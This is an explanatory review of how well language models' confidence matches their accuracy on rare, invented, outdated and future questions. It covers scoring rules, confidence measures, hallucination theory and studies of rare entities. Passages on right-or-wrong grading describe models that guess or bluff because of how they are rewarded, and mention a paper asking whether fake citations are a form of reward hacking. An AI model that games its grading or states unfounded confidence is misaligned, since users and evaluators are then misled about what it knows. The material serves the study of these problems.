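# Calibration of language models on rare, novel and post-cutoff questions

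## What calibration is and why unfamiliar questions test it

Calibration is the agreement between how confident a forecaster is and how often that forecaster turns out to be right. If rain falls on about 80 of every 100 days for which a weather forecaster gives an 80% chance of rain, the forecaster is calibrated at that level. The same test works for a language model (a program trained on a large body of text to predict what comes next), provided there is some way to attach a probability to each of its answers. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, write the condition as

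$$P(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ from 0 to 1,}$$

where $\hat{Y}$ is the model's answer, $Y$ the right answer and $\hat{P}$ the confidence.

The probability on the left is an average over some population of questions, so calibration is a property of a model and a set of questions together. A model can satisfy the condition on popular trivia and fail it badly on questions about obscure villages, people who do not exist, or next month's election.

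### The measures

A finite test can only approximate the condition. Researchers sort the answers into bins by confidence, often ten of equal width, and compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of right answers there. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the size of the bins:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{n_m}{N}\,\left|\text{acc}_m - \text{conf}_m\right|$$

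$N$ is the number of answers, $n_m$ is the number in bin $m$, and $\text{acc}_m$ and $\text{conf}_m$ are the accuracy and mean confidence in that bin. A perfect score is zero. The score depends somewhat on the number of bins. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) points out a worse weakness: where accuracy is high, a model that gives uniformly high confidence can get a deceptively low ECE.

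The Brier score takes each prediction singly and squares the distance between the probability $p_t$ and the outcome $y_t$, which is 1 if the thing happened (or the answer was right) and 0 if not:

$$B = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}(p_t - y_t)^2$$

A lower Brier score is better, and always forecasting 50% scores 0.25. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, Brier (1950) wanted a score that would give weather forecasters no reason to report anything except what they believed. Squared error does this because, if an event has probability $q$, a forecast of $p$ has an expected score of $(p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$, which is smallest when $p = q$. Statisticians call a score with this property a proper scoring rule.

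ECE is not one, and a simple case shows why that matters. Suppose 33% of a set of questions resolve Yes and a forecaster answers 33% to every one of them. The forecaster is perfectly calibrated, with an ECE of zero, and has told nobody which questions are likelier than others. The Brier score is 0.33 × 0.67² + 0.67 × 0.33², or 0.22, barely better than the permanent 50%. Now take a forecaster who gives 75% to 40 questions out of 100, of which 30 resolve Yes, and 5% to the other 60, of which 3 do. The ECE is again zero, but the Brier score is 0.10. Brier had noticed the same thing about rain. It fell on 3 of 10 occasions in a worked example, and a forecaster unable to tell one occasion from another does best by putting down 0.3 every time. (Brier's formula gives 0.42 for this, because it adds up the errors for rain and for no rain. On today's scale it is 0.21.)

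Allan Murphy's decomposition of 1973, which Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, derives in a few lines, pulls the two qualities apart:

$$B = \underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}(p_k - o_k)^2}_{\text{reliability}} \; - \; \underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}(o_k - \bar{o})^2}_{\text{resolution}} \; + \; \underbrace{\bar{o}(1-\bar{o})}_{\text{uncertainty}}$$

Here $p_k$ is one of the distinct probabilities the forecaster uses, $n_k$ is the number of times the forecaster uses it, $o_k$ is the fraction of those times that the event happened, and $\bar{o}$ is the base rate, the fraction of all questions on which the event happened. Reliability is the penalty for miscalibration, so a low value is good despite the name. Resolution is the reward for sorting questions into groups in which the event happens at different rates. Uncertainty depends only on the questions.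 The constant 33% forecast has a reliability of 0, a resolution of 0 and an uncertainty of 0.22. The better forecaster has the same reliability and uncertainty but a resolution of 0.12.

The split matters in practice because, as the meteorologists Zhu and Ebert note, statistical correction after the fact can repair reliability but cannot add resolution. If events that a forecaster rates at 80% consistently happen 60% of the time, a user can read 80% as 60%. No such adjustment helps if the forecaster gives every question the same number.

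Resolution is closely related to discrimination, which means giving higher probabilities to what turns out true than to what turns out false. The usual measure of discrimination for language models is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 is chance. AUROC depends only on the ranking, so halving every confidence of a well-calibrated model would ruin its calibration but leave its AUROC unchanged. In practice, a method can do well on calibration and badly on discrimination, or the reverse. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) compared ten ways of scoring confidence on PopQA, a set of questions about entities of varying popularity. Averaged over ordinary instruction-following models, a score built from the model's attention patterns had an excellent ECE of 0.05 but a poor AUROC of 0.61, while the likelihood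 of the answer's text had an ECE of 0.41 and an AUROC of 0.83. Which score is better depends on whether the user needs a probability or a ranking.

### How a good average hides a bad group

Suppose a model answers 100 familiar questions at 90% confidence and gets 90 right. It then answers 20 questions about rare entities at 80% confidence and gets 6 right.

| Questions | Number | Mean confidence | Right | Calibration error | Brier score |
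|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 100 | 90% | 90 | 0 | 0.09 |
| Rare | 20 | 80% | 6 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| All | 120 | 88% | 96 | 0.08 | 0.15 |

The pooled ECE is (100/120) × 0 + (20/120) × 0.50, or about 0.08, which many readers would consider decent. But on the rare questions, the model's confidence is off by 50 percentage points, and its Brier score is much worse than if it had always given 50% confidence. With 1,000 familiar questions instead of 100, the pooled ECE would drop to 0.01, even though calibration on the rare questions would be unchanged. The pooled AUROC of 0.76 also makes the model look better than it is. It exceeds 0.5 only because of the difference between the groups. Within each group, every answer has the same confidence, so the AUROC is 0.5.

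Pooling can hide miscalibration completely. If the model had given 80% confidence on all 120 questions, the pooled ECE would be zero, because it answered 96 of them (80%) correctly. The model would be underconfident by 0.10 on the familiar questions and overconfident by 0.50 on the rare ones, but the errors would cancel inside a single bin. Neither more bins nor a reliability diagram (the plot of accuracy against confidence) would reveal them, so the only remedy is to score the groups separately.

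This kind of cancellation occurs in real systems. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026) reports a pooled ECE of 0.073 over 1,065 items for a model that picks among listed options. The largest group, 681 items with three to five options, was underconfident by 0.05, while the group with eleven or more options was overconfident by 0.22. In *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes*, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026) searched for badly calibrated regions without predefined groups, in 48 pairings of twelve models with four datasets. In 18 of the pairings, they found a region whose calibration error exceeded the overall figure by at least 0.06. These regions held on average 41% of the test questions. The models had not yet had the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, and the amount of hidden variation differed widely between pairings.

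Small groups of questions also give noisy results. Twenty questions are enough to establish a gap of 0.50, because a model that was truly right 80% of the time would get 6 or fewer right about twice in a million tries. But the standard error for such a model is about 0.09, so twenty questions are far too few to establish a gap of 0.10.

### Ways of reading a model's confidence

All of this presupposes a number for confidence, and a language model does not come with a single one.

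The most direct source of a confidence estimate is the token probability. A model produces text in small pieces called tokens and assigns a probability to each possible next token, so one can compute the probability of an answer's text. This is harder to interpret for open-ended questions, because the same answer can be worded in many ways. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president", which are the same answer but split its probability between them. Lettered options remove this problem, and the largest models in the paper were well calibrated in that format, though later stages of training can worsen calibration.

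The text before an answer also affects the probability a model assigns to it. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) tested five open models on four datasets, holding each answer fixed and changing only the prompt before it when reading the token probability. The average score (a geometric mean over the answer's tokens) was 0.15 after a bare question and 0.73 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer. In 8 of the 20 model-dataset combinations, changing the prompt also changed whether token probability or stated confidence was better calibrated.

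Stated confidence is a probability that the model writes out in words or digits. A typical prompt, such as the one in *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026), contains the question, the model's own answer and an instruction to give a score from 0 to 100. This works with any model, even if its developers do not expose token probabilities. How well the score matches the chance of being right has to be measured. On PopQA, stated confidence had the worst ECE of the ten methods compared above, at 0.59.

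One can also estimate a model's confidence by asking it the same question many times and counting how many answers agree with the one under test. If 7 of 10 agree, the confidence is 0.7. But this measures consistency, and a model can be consistently wrong. *Mind the Generation Process* (2025) gives the hypothetical example of a model that answers "3" to "1 + 1" in 8 of 10 samples, so that answer gets a confidence of 0.8.

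The last measure is P(True), which Kadavath and colleagues introduced. The tester shows the model a proposed answer, asks whether it is true or false, and reads the token probabilities of the two replies, $p_T$ and $p_F$. The model's confidence is $p_T/(p_T + p_F)$. This avoids the wording problem because there are only two possible replies. A related quantity, P(IK), for "I know", estimates the probability that the model will answer a question correctly before any answer is proposed.

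No method of measuring a model's confidence has proved clearly best. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared three methods for one model on 50 hard science questions. Agreement among samples had a rank correlation of 0.31 with correctness, stated confidence 0.21 and P(True) 0.19, but the margins of error were wide enough to make this order doubtful. A calibration result therefore always depends on both the model and the method used to measure its confidence.

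### Why an abstention rate does not measure calibration

Many tests of unfamiliar questions record only whether the model answers or abstains. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) analyse abstention as what happens when a model's internal confidence falls below some threshold. In one model, they found that directly strengthening the internal confidence signal reduced abstention and weakening it increased abstention. An abstention rate, however, depends on both the confidence and the threshold. If two models have identical, perfectly calibrated confidence, but one answers whenever its confidence is above 30% and the other only above 70%, their abstention rates will differ solely because of their thresholds.

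A single line of the prompt can change a model's abstention policy. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested twelve versions of small open models with instructions to answer only if the probability of being right exceeded a given threshold. At a threshold of 75%, the models abstained on 20% of questions, but this rose to 91% when the prompt also restricted the reply to an answer or "I abstain". With that line included, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% reduced abstention by 0.8 percentage points, when it should have increased it. The larger models that Kumaran and colleagues tested did respond to the threshold in their instructions, so Moon's result may be partly due to model size. It is still a good reason not to infer a model's confidence from its abstention rate.

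Two common kinds of score run into this. Tests with invented questions often reward abstention, and Meng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Know2Guess*, show how a perfect mark can mislead. The model Qwen3-8B abstained on every question that had no supported answer. It also abstained on 36% of the questions that did have one, and on those it chose to answer its stated confidence had an ECE of 0.42. The other case is the "hallucination rate" of Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, which is the number of wrong answers divided by all questions that the model did not get fully right:

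$$\text{hallucination rate} = \frac{\text{wrong}}{\text{partly right} + \text{wrong} + \text{abstained}}$$

They describe the hallucination rate as bearing on calibration, but their test doesn't require models to state a probability. A model that attempted every question, gave no partly right answers, and assigned 30% confidence to each answer it had a 30% chance of getting right would have an ECE of zero and a hallucination rate of 100%. The rate is useful for estimating how often a model will bluff, but it doesn't measure calibration.

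### Four kinds of unfamiliar question

"Unfamiliar" covers several situations, and they differ in what the training data could have taught the model.

| Kind | Example | Was the right answer in the training data? |
|---|---|---|
| Rare | The birth year of a minor nineteenth-century engineer | Usually yes, but only a few times |
| Invented or new | The river through a town that the tester made up; the founder of a company younger than the model | No. For the invented town there is no answer at all |
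| Changed since training | The current holder of an office that has changed hands | No, but an answer that used to be right was |
| Not yet resolved | Whether a named city will get rain next Tuesday | No, and nobody had it |

A model with perfect recall could answer rare questions from its training data, but not the other types in the table. Rare questions are hard because many of the facts they ask for follow no pattern. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of birthdays. A model that has not learned a particular person's birthday cannot work it out from other facts. If it guesses a date, a calibrated model should give that guess a confidence not far above 1 in 365.

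When a question is about an invented entity, a model should have close to zero confidence in any specific answer, and its task is to detect that it has no basis for one. Meng and colleagues construct such questions by making up names, joining familiar things in an undocumented relation, or leaving out a necessary detail. Brand-new entities are also absent from the training data, but questions about them do have right answers, which retrieval (supplying the model with documents before it answers) could provide.

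Facts that have changed since training are perhaps the most likely to make a model overconfident. The training data may repeat the old answer hundreds of times, so all the usual signs that the model knows the answer are present. A calibrated model would have to lower its confidence according to how quickly such facts change and how long ago its training data ended. That end date is less clear than developers' stated cutoffs suggest.

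Forecasters can't recall the answer to an unresolved question, so they must rely on evidence and base rates, and even an ideal forecaster's estimate will often be far from 0% or 100%. Some tests use future events. *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act* (2026), for example, uses questions about future prices, sports fixtures and rainfall. Other tests use events that happened after training and have since resolved. Calibration is calculated as it is for factual questions, except that each bin compares the average forecast with the frequency of Yes outcomes, instead of comparing confidence with the share of right answers. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) describes this change for its forecasting benchmark.

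With all four kinds of question, a tester can eventually check the answer, or establish that there is none, while the model had little or no chance to learn it. Testers can therefore use them to distinguish two explanations for a low ECE that familiar questions of even difficulty cannot separate. The model's confidence may fall where its knowledge is thin, or the model may give nearly the same confidence to every answer, at a level that happens to match its accuracy on the usual test material. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) reports a case close to the second explanation. Across twelve combinations of models and product catalogues, average stated confidence stayed between 67 and 86 out of 100, while the share of recommended items that were in the catalogue ranged from 39% to 99%. Whether a model was overconfident or underconfident depended mostly on the catalogue.

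Unfamiliar questions also tend to be harder, so a drop in calibration on rare entities may be due to difficulty rather than unfamiliarity. Only a test that matches familiar and unfamiliar questions for accuracy can separate the two.

Correcting the confidence on familiar questions first doesn't help much either. The standard corrections assume, as Guo and colleagues state, that the questions used to fit them come from the same distribution as the test questions. When Kadavath and colleagues trained models to predict P(IK) on trivia, the predictions could still rank questions in mathematics and code to some extent but were poorly calibrated there. *Zuse* (2026), which describes a decision model for European languages, found that a new task needed its own recalibration, while a known task in a new language needed less. Moon used a correction to P(True), fitted on general trivia, to decide which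 PopQA questions a model should answer. At the 75% threshold, this scored worse than letting the models decide with the "I abstain" line in the prompt.

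## What theory predicts about confidence where training data is thin

Developers first pretrain a base model to predict the next token across a huge body of text, then post-train it into an assistant. Pretraining has no explicit target for confidence, but we have good theoretical reason to expect a base model to be calibrated on text like its training text. The same reasoning shows where calibration may fail.

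### Why next-word training tends to produce calibration

Pretraining minimises log loss (also called cross-entropy), the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Like the Brier score, log loss is a proper scoring rule. If an answer is right with probability $q$ and the model gives it probability $p$, the expected loss is

$$-q\ln p-(1-q)\ln(1-p),$$

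which is smallest when $p=q$.

*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley et al., 2025) gives the example of a model that is right only 60% of the time when its confidence is 70%. If each answer is treated as either right or wrong, the model's average loss on those questions is 0.696. Lowering its confidence to 60% on all of them would reduce the loss to 0.673. A large network could easily learn such a simple adjustment, so it should already have done so during training. After training, a base model should have few such easy improvements left, and therefore few systematic gaps between confidence and accuracy.

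*When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) gives a precise condition for calibration in yes/no predictions. A predictor is perfectly calibrated on a body of data exactly when no rule that adjusts its probabilities, based only on those probabilities, would lower its expected loss on that data. Real networks can apply only fairly smooth rules, so the paper also gives an approximate version. For squared error, the square of the smoothed calibration error is at most the reduction in loss from the best smooth rule. If no such rule lowers the loss by more than 0.0001, the smoothed calibration error is at most 0.01.

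A model can minimise a proper loss and still be poorly calibrated. Błasiok and colleagues show this with logistic regression, which fits an S-shaped curve to the data. In their example, cases labelled No are spread evenly between −3 and 1, and cases labelled Yes between −1 and 3. Every case in the overlap has a 50% chance of being a Yes, but the best S-curve climbs steadily through it and so gives most of those cases the wrong probability. Flattening the curve there would reduce the loss, but logistic regression can't do that. Large networks are more flexible, but they can still lose calibration if developers train them repeatedly on a small dataset, because the loss on the training data then stops tracking the loss on new data. This is how Błasiok and colleagues explain the poorly calibrated image classifiers that Guo and colleagues studied in 2017.

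A language model also has to spread any correction over many tokens. To lower its confidence in the answer "Paris" across all wordings, it has to estimate how likely it is to give that answer before it writes the first word. Nakkiran and colleagues therefore predicted that base models would be calibrated when they answer directly, but not necessarily when they reason at length first. They ran over 650 experiments on open models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, using two sets of mathematics problems and two of factual questions. They measured confidence by the agreement among 50 sampled answers to each question, counting different wordings of an answer as the same. Nearly all the base models that answered directly were well calibrated, including small ones, even on SimpleQA, a set of factual questions chosen to be hard for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. The explanation is still partly conjecture, because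 Nakkiran and colleagues proved that calibration is equivalent to having no easy improvement left, but not that pretraining removes every easy improvement.

### Rare groups and a changed world

All these results concern an average over one distribution of data. Suppose one question in 10,000 belongs to an obscure group on which the model gives 80% confidence and is right 30% of the time. Correcting this would reduce log loss by 0.58 on each question in the group, but by only 0.00006 averaged over all questions. The correction from 70% to 60%, applied to every question, would reduce average log loss by almost 400 times as much, and it is easier to learn. If the model also gives 80% confidence on many familiar questions and is right on 80% of those, it has to recognise the obscure group to correct it, because an adjustment based on confidence alone would make the familiar questions miscalibrated.

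A model could still lower its log loss a great deal by learning a general cue for "I have seen little about this", because obscure topics together make up a large part of the training text, though each is a tiny part. Whether networks learn such a cue is an empirical question. Nakkiran and colleagues say in a footnote that calibration requires the test questions to be a reasonably large part of the pretraining distribution and the model to have no easy improvements left on that part. They would not expect calibration on TruthfulQA, for example, which is built around common misconceptions.

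Changes in the world after the training text was written are a more serious problem, because training minimised the average loss over that older text. If 95% of the passages that name the holder of some office name the same person, a model minimises log loss on them by giving that name 95% probability, but the correct probability may be zero once someone else takes office.

### Why calibrated generation produces falsehoods

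Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, proved a result about facts that follow no pattern, such as those in a post about what a particular person ate for lunch, where, when and why. They made the setting as favourable to the model as possible. Every training document is true and contains at most one such fact, the world does not change, and the model generates text with no prompt to mislead it.

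The proof starts from the missing mass, the probability that the next document from the same source contains a fact that is not in the training data. If we remove one training document at random, its fact is absent from the remaining documents exactly when it occurs only once in the whole collection. The share of training documents whose fact occurs only once is therefore a good estimate of the missing mass. This is the Good–Turing estimate, which Kalai and Vempala call the monofact rate, $\widehat{MF}$.

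A calibrated model must put about this much probability on statements it has not seen, because the source does. But the model cannot tell which unseen statements are true, and the false ones vastly outnumber the true ones, so nearly all of that probability falls on falsehoods. With at least 99% probability over training sets of $n$ documents,

$$\text{falsehood rate} \;\ge\; \widehat{MF} - \text{miscalibration} - \frac{300\times\text{number of facts}}{\text{number of possible falsehoods}} - \frac{7}{\sqrt{n}}.$$

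"Calibration" here has the unusual meaning that all statements the model generates with probability $z$ have an average probability of $z$ in the source. The theorem does not concern the confidence that a model reports. A made-up birthday is almost certainly false even if the model correctly reports a confidence of 1 in 365.

Suppose the training data contains 100 million questions about people's birthdays, each with the right answer. Of these, 80 million concern 2 million well-known people, at 40 mentions each, and 20 million concern people who are mentioned once. Birthdays seen once make up 20% of mentions, although they belong to 91% of the people. About 20% of new birthday questions from the same source will then be about someone whose birthday the model never saw. Because the training text always answers with a date, a calibrated base model does too, and for these people it is wrong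 364 times in 365. So roughly 20% of all its birthday answers are false.

The formula above is too loose for this case. Each person has one true birthday and 364 false ones, so the third term is 300/364, or 0.82. A later theorem by Kalai and colleagues, in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, applies directly to questions and answers and replaces that term with 2/364. With the numbers above, it gives a floor of 18.0% on the error rate, minus any miscalibration. It also shows that some calibrated model has an error rate of at most 20.1%, so the floor cannot be much higher.

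The argument does not apply to facts that recur often, such as national capitals, or to facts that follow rules, such as sums. Kalai and Vempala point out that it mostly does not apply to references to books and articles either, since these tend to appear in several places. Models were nevertheless notorious for inventing references, which Kalai and Vempala suggest may come from limited model capacity. The theorem gives a minimum rate of falsehoods, and the actual rate can be much higher.

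### From generating answers to judging them

The paper of 2025 derives its results from a simpler task, deciding whether a given statement is valid. Imagine a test in which half the items are valid statements from the training distribution and half are plausible errors picked at random from a set $E$. Any language model can take this test: it accepts a statement if it would generate it with probability above $1/|E|$, and otherwise rejects it. Kalai and colleagues proved that

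$$\text{generation error} \;\ge\; 2\times\text{judging error} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta,$$

where $|V|$ is the number of valid statements and $\delta$ measures miscalibration.

A model can misjudge an item in two ways. If it accepts an error, it would generate that error with probability above $1/|E|$. This is more than twice the item's share of the test, $1/(2|E|)$, which explains the factor of two. If the model rejects valid statements, the argument depends on calibration. A calibrated model must put the same total probability on statements below the threshold as the training text does. The valid ones can receive at most $1/|E|$ each, so the rest goes to errors. The difference between the model's total and the training text's is $\delta$. Kalai and colleagues show that $\delta$ also equals the slope of the log loss when one scales the probabilities above the threshold up or down, so a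 nonzero $\delta$ means there is another easy improvement that training should already have made.

If the model has never seen a person's birthday, it can judge no better than chance, so its judging error is near one half and its generation error is near one. The formula also covers mistakes unrelated to rarity, such as miscounting the letters in a word, which a better model can avoid.

### Objections and replies

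Kalai and Vempala left out the option of declining to answer. The 2025 theorem counts "I don't know" as a valid response, and the same lower bound on errors still holds for base models. A base model imitates its training text, so if birthday questions are answered there, the model answers them too. Kalai and colleagues agree that a system could avoid falsehoods altogether by looking up answers to a fixed list of questions, doing arithmetic with a calculator and otherwise saying "I don't know". That system would not be calibrated in their sense, because it would abstain far more often than people do in the training text.

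Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) take this further in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, a revised version of the argument for the journal *Nature*. They write that aligned models should avoid hallucination and should therefore be poorly calibrated. Calibration here refers only to how closely a model's output matches its training text. An assistant can decline to name an unknown birthday and still give a calibrated probability for any particular date if asked, so honest confidence does not conflict with avoiding falsehoods.

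Giving up calibration is not enough to avoid falsehoods, as Das and Srivastava (2026) show in *Innovation*. Within Kalai and Vempala's framework, a model that innovates, meaning it gives any probability to statements outside its training data, will with high probability produce falsehoods whether or not it is calibrated. A calibrated model must innovate when the missing mass is large. More training data does not help as long as the model still innovates. The framework does not let models abstain, so the remaining way to avoid falsehoods is to repeat only what was in the training data.

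One weakness of the theory is that it treats facts as arbitrary, when many are partly predictable. Kalai and Vempala give the example of people who eat the same lunch every day. A model that learned such habits could make fewer errors than the theorem implies. The share of facts seen once is best used as a rough guide to which kinds of question models will tend to get wrong, although Kalai and colleagues report that later experiments by Miao and Kearns largely support the predicted relationship.

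### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

If pretraining produces guesses, post-training could in principle remove them. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this. Most give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so any guess with some chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined in 2025, nine gave no credit for abstaining. They note that some questions have no answer anyone could find, so better search and larger models would not remove the incentive.

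They propose announcing a penalty for errors. With one point for a right answer, zero for abstaining and a loss of $t/(1-t)$ points for an error, answering has a higher expected score than abstaining only if the chance of being right exceeds $t$. For $t = 75\%$, the penalty is 3 points.

The *Nature* paper tests the incentive on SimpleQA with four leading models of late 2025. Each model answered twice and abstained if its answers disagreed. For Gemini 3 Pro, this cut wrong answers from 28% of questions to 9%, but right answers also fell, from 71% to 61%. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected the change. When the prompt stated the scoring rule and the procedure followed it, answering twice scored higher for all four models. Without the second answer, all four scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9 points, so they would have done better by never answering. Kalai and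 colleagues interpret this as overconfidence. But the models may have had reasonable confidence and failed to apply the threshold, as the small models in Moon's experiments did.

The argument about grading explains why a model answers when it should abstain. It does not by itself explain a wrong stated confidence, which is separate from the decision to answer. The theory also does not measure how much of the problem comes from grading. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) notes that Kalai and colleagues name both lack of knowledge and the incentive to answer as causes, but do not separate them empirically. It proposes separating them by comparing obscure but real items with unanswerable ones, because the model knows almost equally little about both but the honest answer differs.

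### What post-training does to calibration

Post-training can also damage the probabilities themselves more directly. Suppose that, given what a model has learned, one answer is 60% likely to be right and another 40%. Log loss is lowest on average when the model assigns them those probabilities. If the developer instead gives the model one point for each right answer, as is common in reinforcement learning, answering in a 60/40 split earns 0.6² + 0.4², or 0.52 points on average, while always giving the first answer earns 0.60. This reward pushes the model towards giving one answer every time, and then both its token probabilities and the agreement among its samples suggest near certainty.

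The best-known evidence comes from OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), which plotted confidence against accuracy on multiple-choice questions. GPT-4 was well calibrated as a base model but clearly less so after reinforcement learning. Its ability barely changed, with an average exam score of 73.7% before post-training and 74.0% after.

In newer work on open models, Nakkiran and colleagues also found that many post-trained models were miscalibrated, usually overconfident. They compared three versions of the same 7-billion-parameter model. The base model and a version trained further with log loss on example dialogues were better calibrated than a version with additional training on which of two answers people prefer. So the training objective seems to matter more than whether a model has been post-trained. Reasoning before answering also worsened calibration in mathematics, sometimes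 by making models underconfident. On school problems, the most common of the 50 sampled answers was almost always right but often made up only a modest share of the samples.

The chat format may cause some of the miscalibration in post-trained models. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) notes that earlier studies had tested these models only in that format, and raises the question of whether they are miscalibrated outside it. According to *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026), post-trained models are significantly more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer from a user. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) found that in the older Llama 2, the chat version's answers depended more on how a question was worded than the base version's did.

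Overconfidence of this kind should cause the largest calibration errors where the model knows least. A model that always gives 100% confidence has a calibration error of one minus its accuracy, which is 0.05 if it is right 95% of the time but 0.70 if it is right 30% of the time.

### Predictions for the four kinds of question

On rare facts, a base model should guess often and be wrong at least about as often as the share of facts that appear only once in its training data. Its sampled answers should also differ from one another, which would make its confidence suitably low. The model could plausibly be calibrated over rare facts as a whole if it has learned a general cue for unfamiliarity, but no theorem guarantees this for a particular small group of them. Post-training with right-or-wrong rewards should make the model overconfident. The theory predicts very little about confidence stated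 in words or digits, because log loss on ordinary text does not tie a written "80%" to the model's own accuracy.

Questions about invented entities fall outside the training distribution, so the calibration guarantee no longer applies. Text rarely asks about something that does not exist and then says so, and Kalai and Vempala observe that a base model is therefore unlikely to admit ignorance. It will probably complete the sentence as if the thing were real. Its confidence will depend on how many completions are plausible. An invented person's birthday could be any of 365 dates, but an invented village with a Welsh name may strongly suggest Wales. The same guess could be right for a new entity that does exist.

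The theory predicts the worst overconfidence on facts that have changed since the training data ended, and the share of facts seen only once in training does not indicate it. A model could learn from dated documents how often such facts change, but pretraining never tests it on dates after its data ends.

A model may be roughly calibrated on future events where base rates are stable and the training text reports them fairly, because it can forecast from regularities in that text. Training with log loss helps calibration on these questions only indirectly. Much of the text about an event is written after the outcome, and knowing what happened helps a model predict that text. Text written beforehand mostly teaches a model what forecasters wrote, including any biases. Grading forecasts as right or wrong does not help calibration, since it rewards picking the likelier outcome and gives a forecast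 of 51% the same credit as one of 99%.

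## Tests on rare entities and sparsely documented facts

Models are less accurate on subjects that their training data barely mentions, but theory does not settle whether their confidence falls too. If confidence falls as fast as accuracy, a model can be calibrated on obscure subjects despite knowing very little about them, but if it falls more slowly, the model becomes more overconfident as subjects get rarer. A useful test therefore measures accuracy and confidence on the same questions and sorts those questions by how rare their subjects are.

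### Measuring rarity

Three older studies established that models are less accurate on rarer entities and facts. *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal et al., 2023) counted the training documents that mention both the subject of a question and its answer, and found that models recall a fact better when more documents support it. *When Not to Trust Language Models* (Mallen et al., 2023) introduced PopQA, which pairs each question with the view count of its subject's Wikipedia page. *Head-to-Tail* (Sun et al., 2024) sorted entities into three groups by popularity and found that accuracy declined from each group to the next less popular one.

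Most developers do not publish their training data, so researchers usually need a stand-in for how often a fact appears there.

| Measure | What it counts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Page views | Visits to the entity's Wikipedia page | Reflects readers' interest rather than the amount of text, and may include months after training ended |
| Sitelinks | Wikipedia pages on the entity in different languages | Gives a low rank to someone famous in only one country |
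| Recorded claims | Statements about the entity in Wikidata, a public database of facts | Depends on which subjects the database's editors have covered |
| Supporting documents | Documents that mention the question's subject and its answer together | Two names can share a page that does not state the fact |
| Exact corpus counts | Appearances of the entity's name in the model's own training data | Needs public training data, misses other wordings and confuses namesakes |

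Most of these measures capture the rarity of the entity, not of the fact. A singer's page may get millions of visits even though hardly any text names the singer's primary school. Counting how often the subject and answer are mentioned together comes closer to measuring the rarity of the fact. Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *Popular but Wrong*, found that this count correlated more strongly with accuracy overall than the popularity of either the subject or the answer. Page views are a rougher but reasonable guide. Abdallah, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options*, compared them with signs of familiarity inside 22 models and found an average rank correlation of 0.70.

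Researchers can now count exactly how often an entity or fact appears in some models' training data, because a few developers publish everything they train on. *LMEnt* (2025) improves on searching for names by linking each mention to a particular entity. It also shows that a small model learned some facts and forgot others throughout training, so two facts with the same count may not be equally well known at the end. *QuCo-RAG* (2025) applies counts from one public corpus to GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, on the argument that large web collections overlap heavily. Some testers avoid counting by using invented entities, which should not appear in any training data.

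The long tail has no agreed threshold. Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, argue that low frequency is necessary but not sufficient for knowledge to count as long-tail, and that language, culture, specialist subject matter and time also affect what models fail to learn.

### Accuracy and confidence from common to rare entities

In *ComparisonQA* (2024), every model was both less accurate and more uncertain on rare entities than on common ones, so confidence moved in the right direction. But the paper measured open models' uncertainty by perplexity, which is not on the same scale as accuracy, so the results don't show whether their confidence fell enough to match the drop in accuracy.

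In a later experiment, reported in *LUMOS*, Ye, Kim and colleagues (2026) searched the whole public training corpus of OLMo 2, a family of open models, for the names of entities. They compared a group of the most frequent entities with an equally large group whose names appear exactly once, the kind of material that Kalai and Vempala's theorem concerns. Another model wrote a four-option question about each entity from a passage in the corpus. The assistants then answered each question repeatedly, and the share of answers that chose the most common option can serve as a measure of confidence.

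| Model size (parameters) | Accuracy, common → rare | Agreement, common → rare | Overconfidence, common → rare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 86.5% → 53.6% | 92.7% → 74.0% | 6 → 20 points |
| 13 billion | 87.7% → 60.9% | 94.4% → 76.0% | 7 → 15 points |
| 32 billion | 92.2% → 68.2% | 97.0% → 82.5% | 5 → 14 points |

On rare entities, confidence fell only 57% to 69% as much as accuracy, so overconfidence more than doubled at every model size. The largest model was more accurate on rare entities than the smallest, but the drop in its confidence fell short of the drop in its accuracy by a similar proportion. Even with five example questions in the prompt, overconfidence on rare entities was still between 12 and 19 points.

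Ye and colleagues also had each model judge whether its own answers were right. On rare entities, the largest model's judgments were correct 67% of the time, slightly below the 68% it would have scored by calling every answer right.

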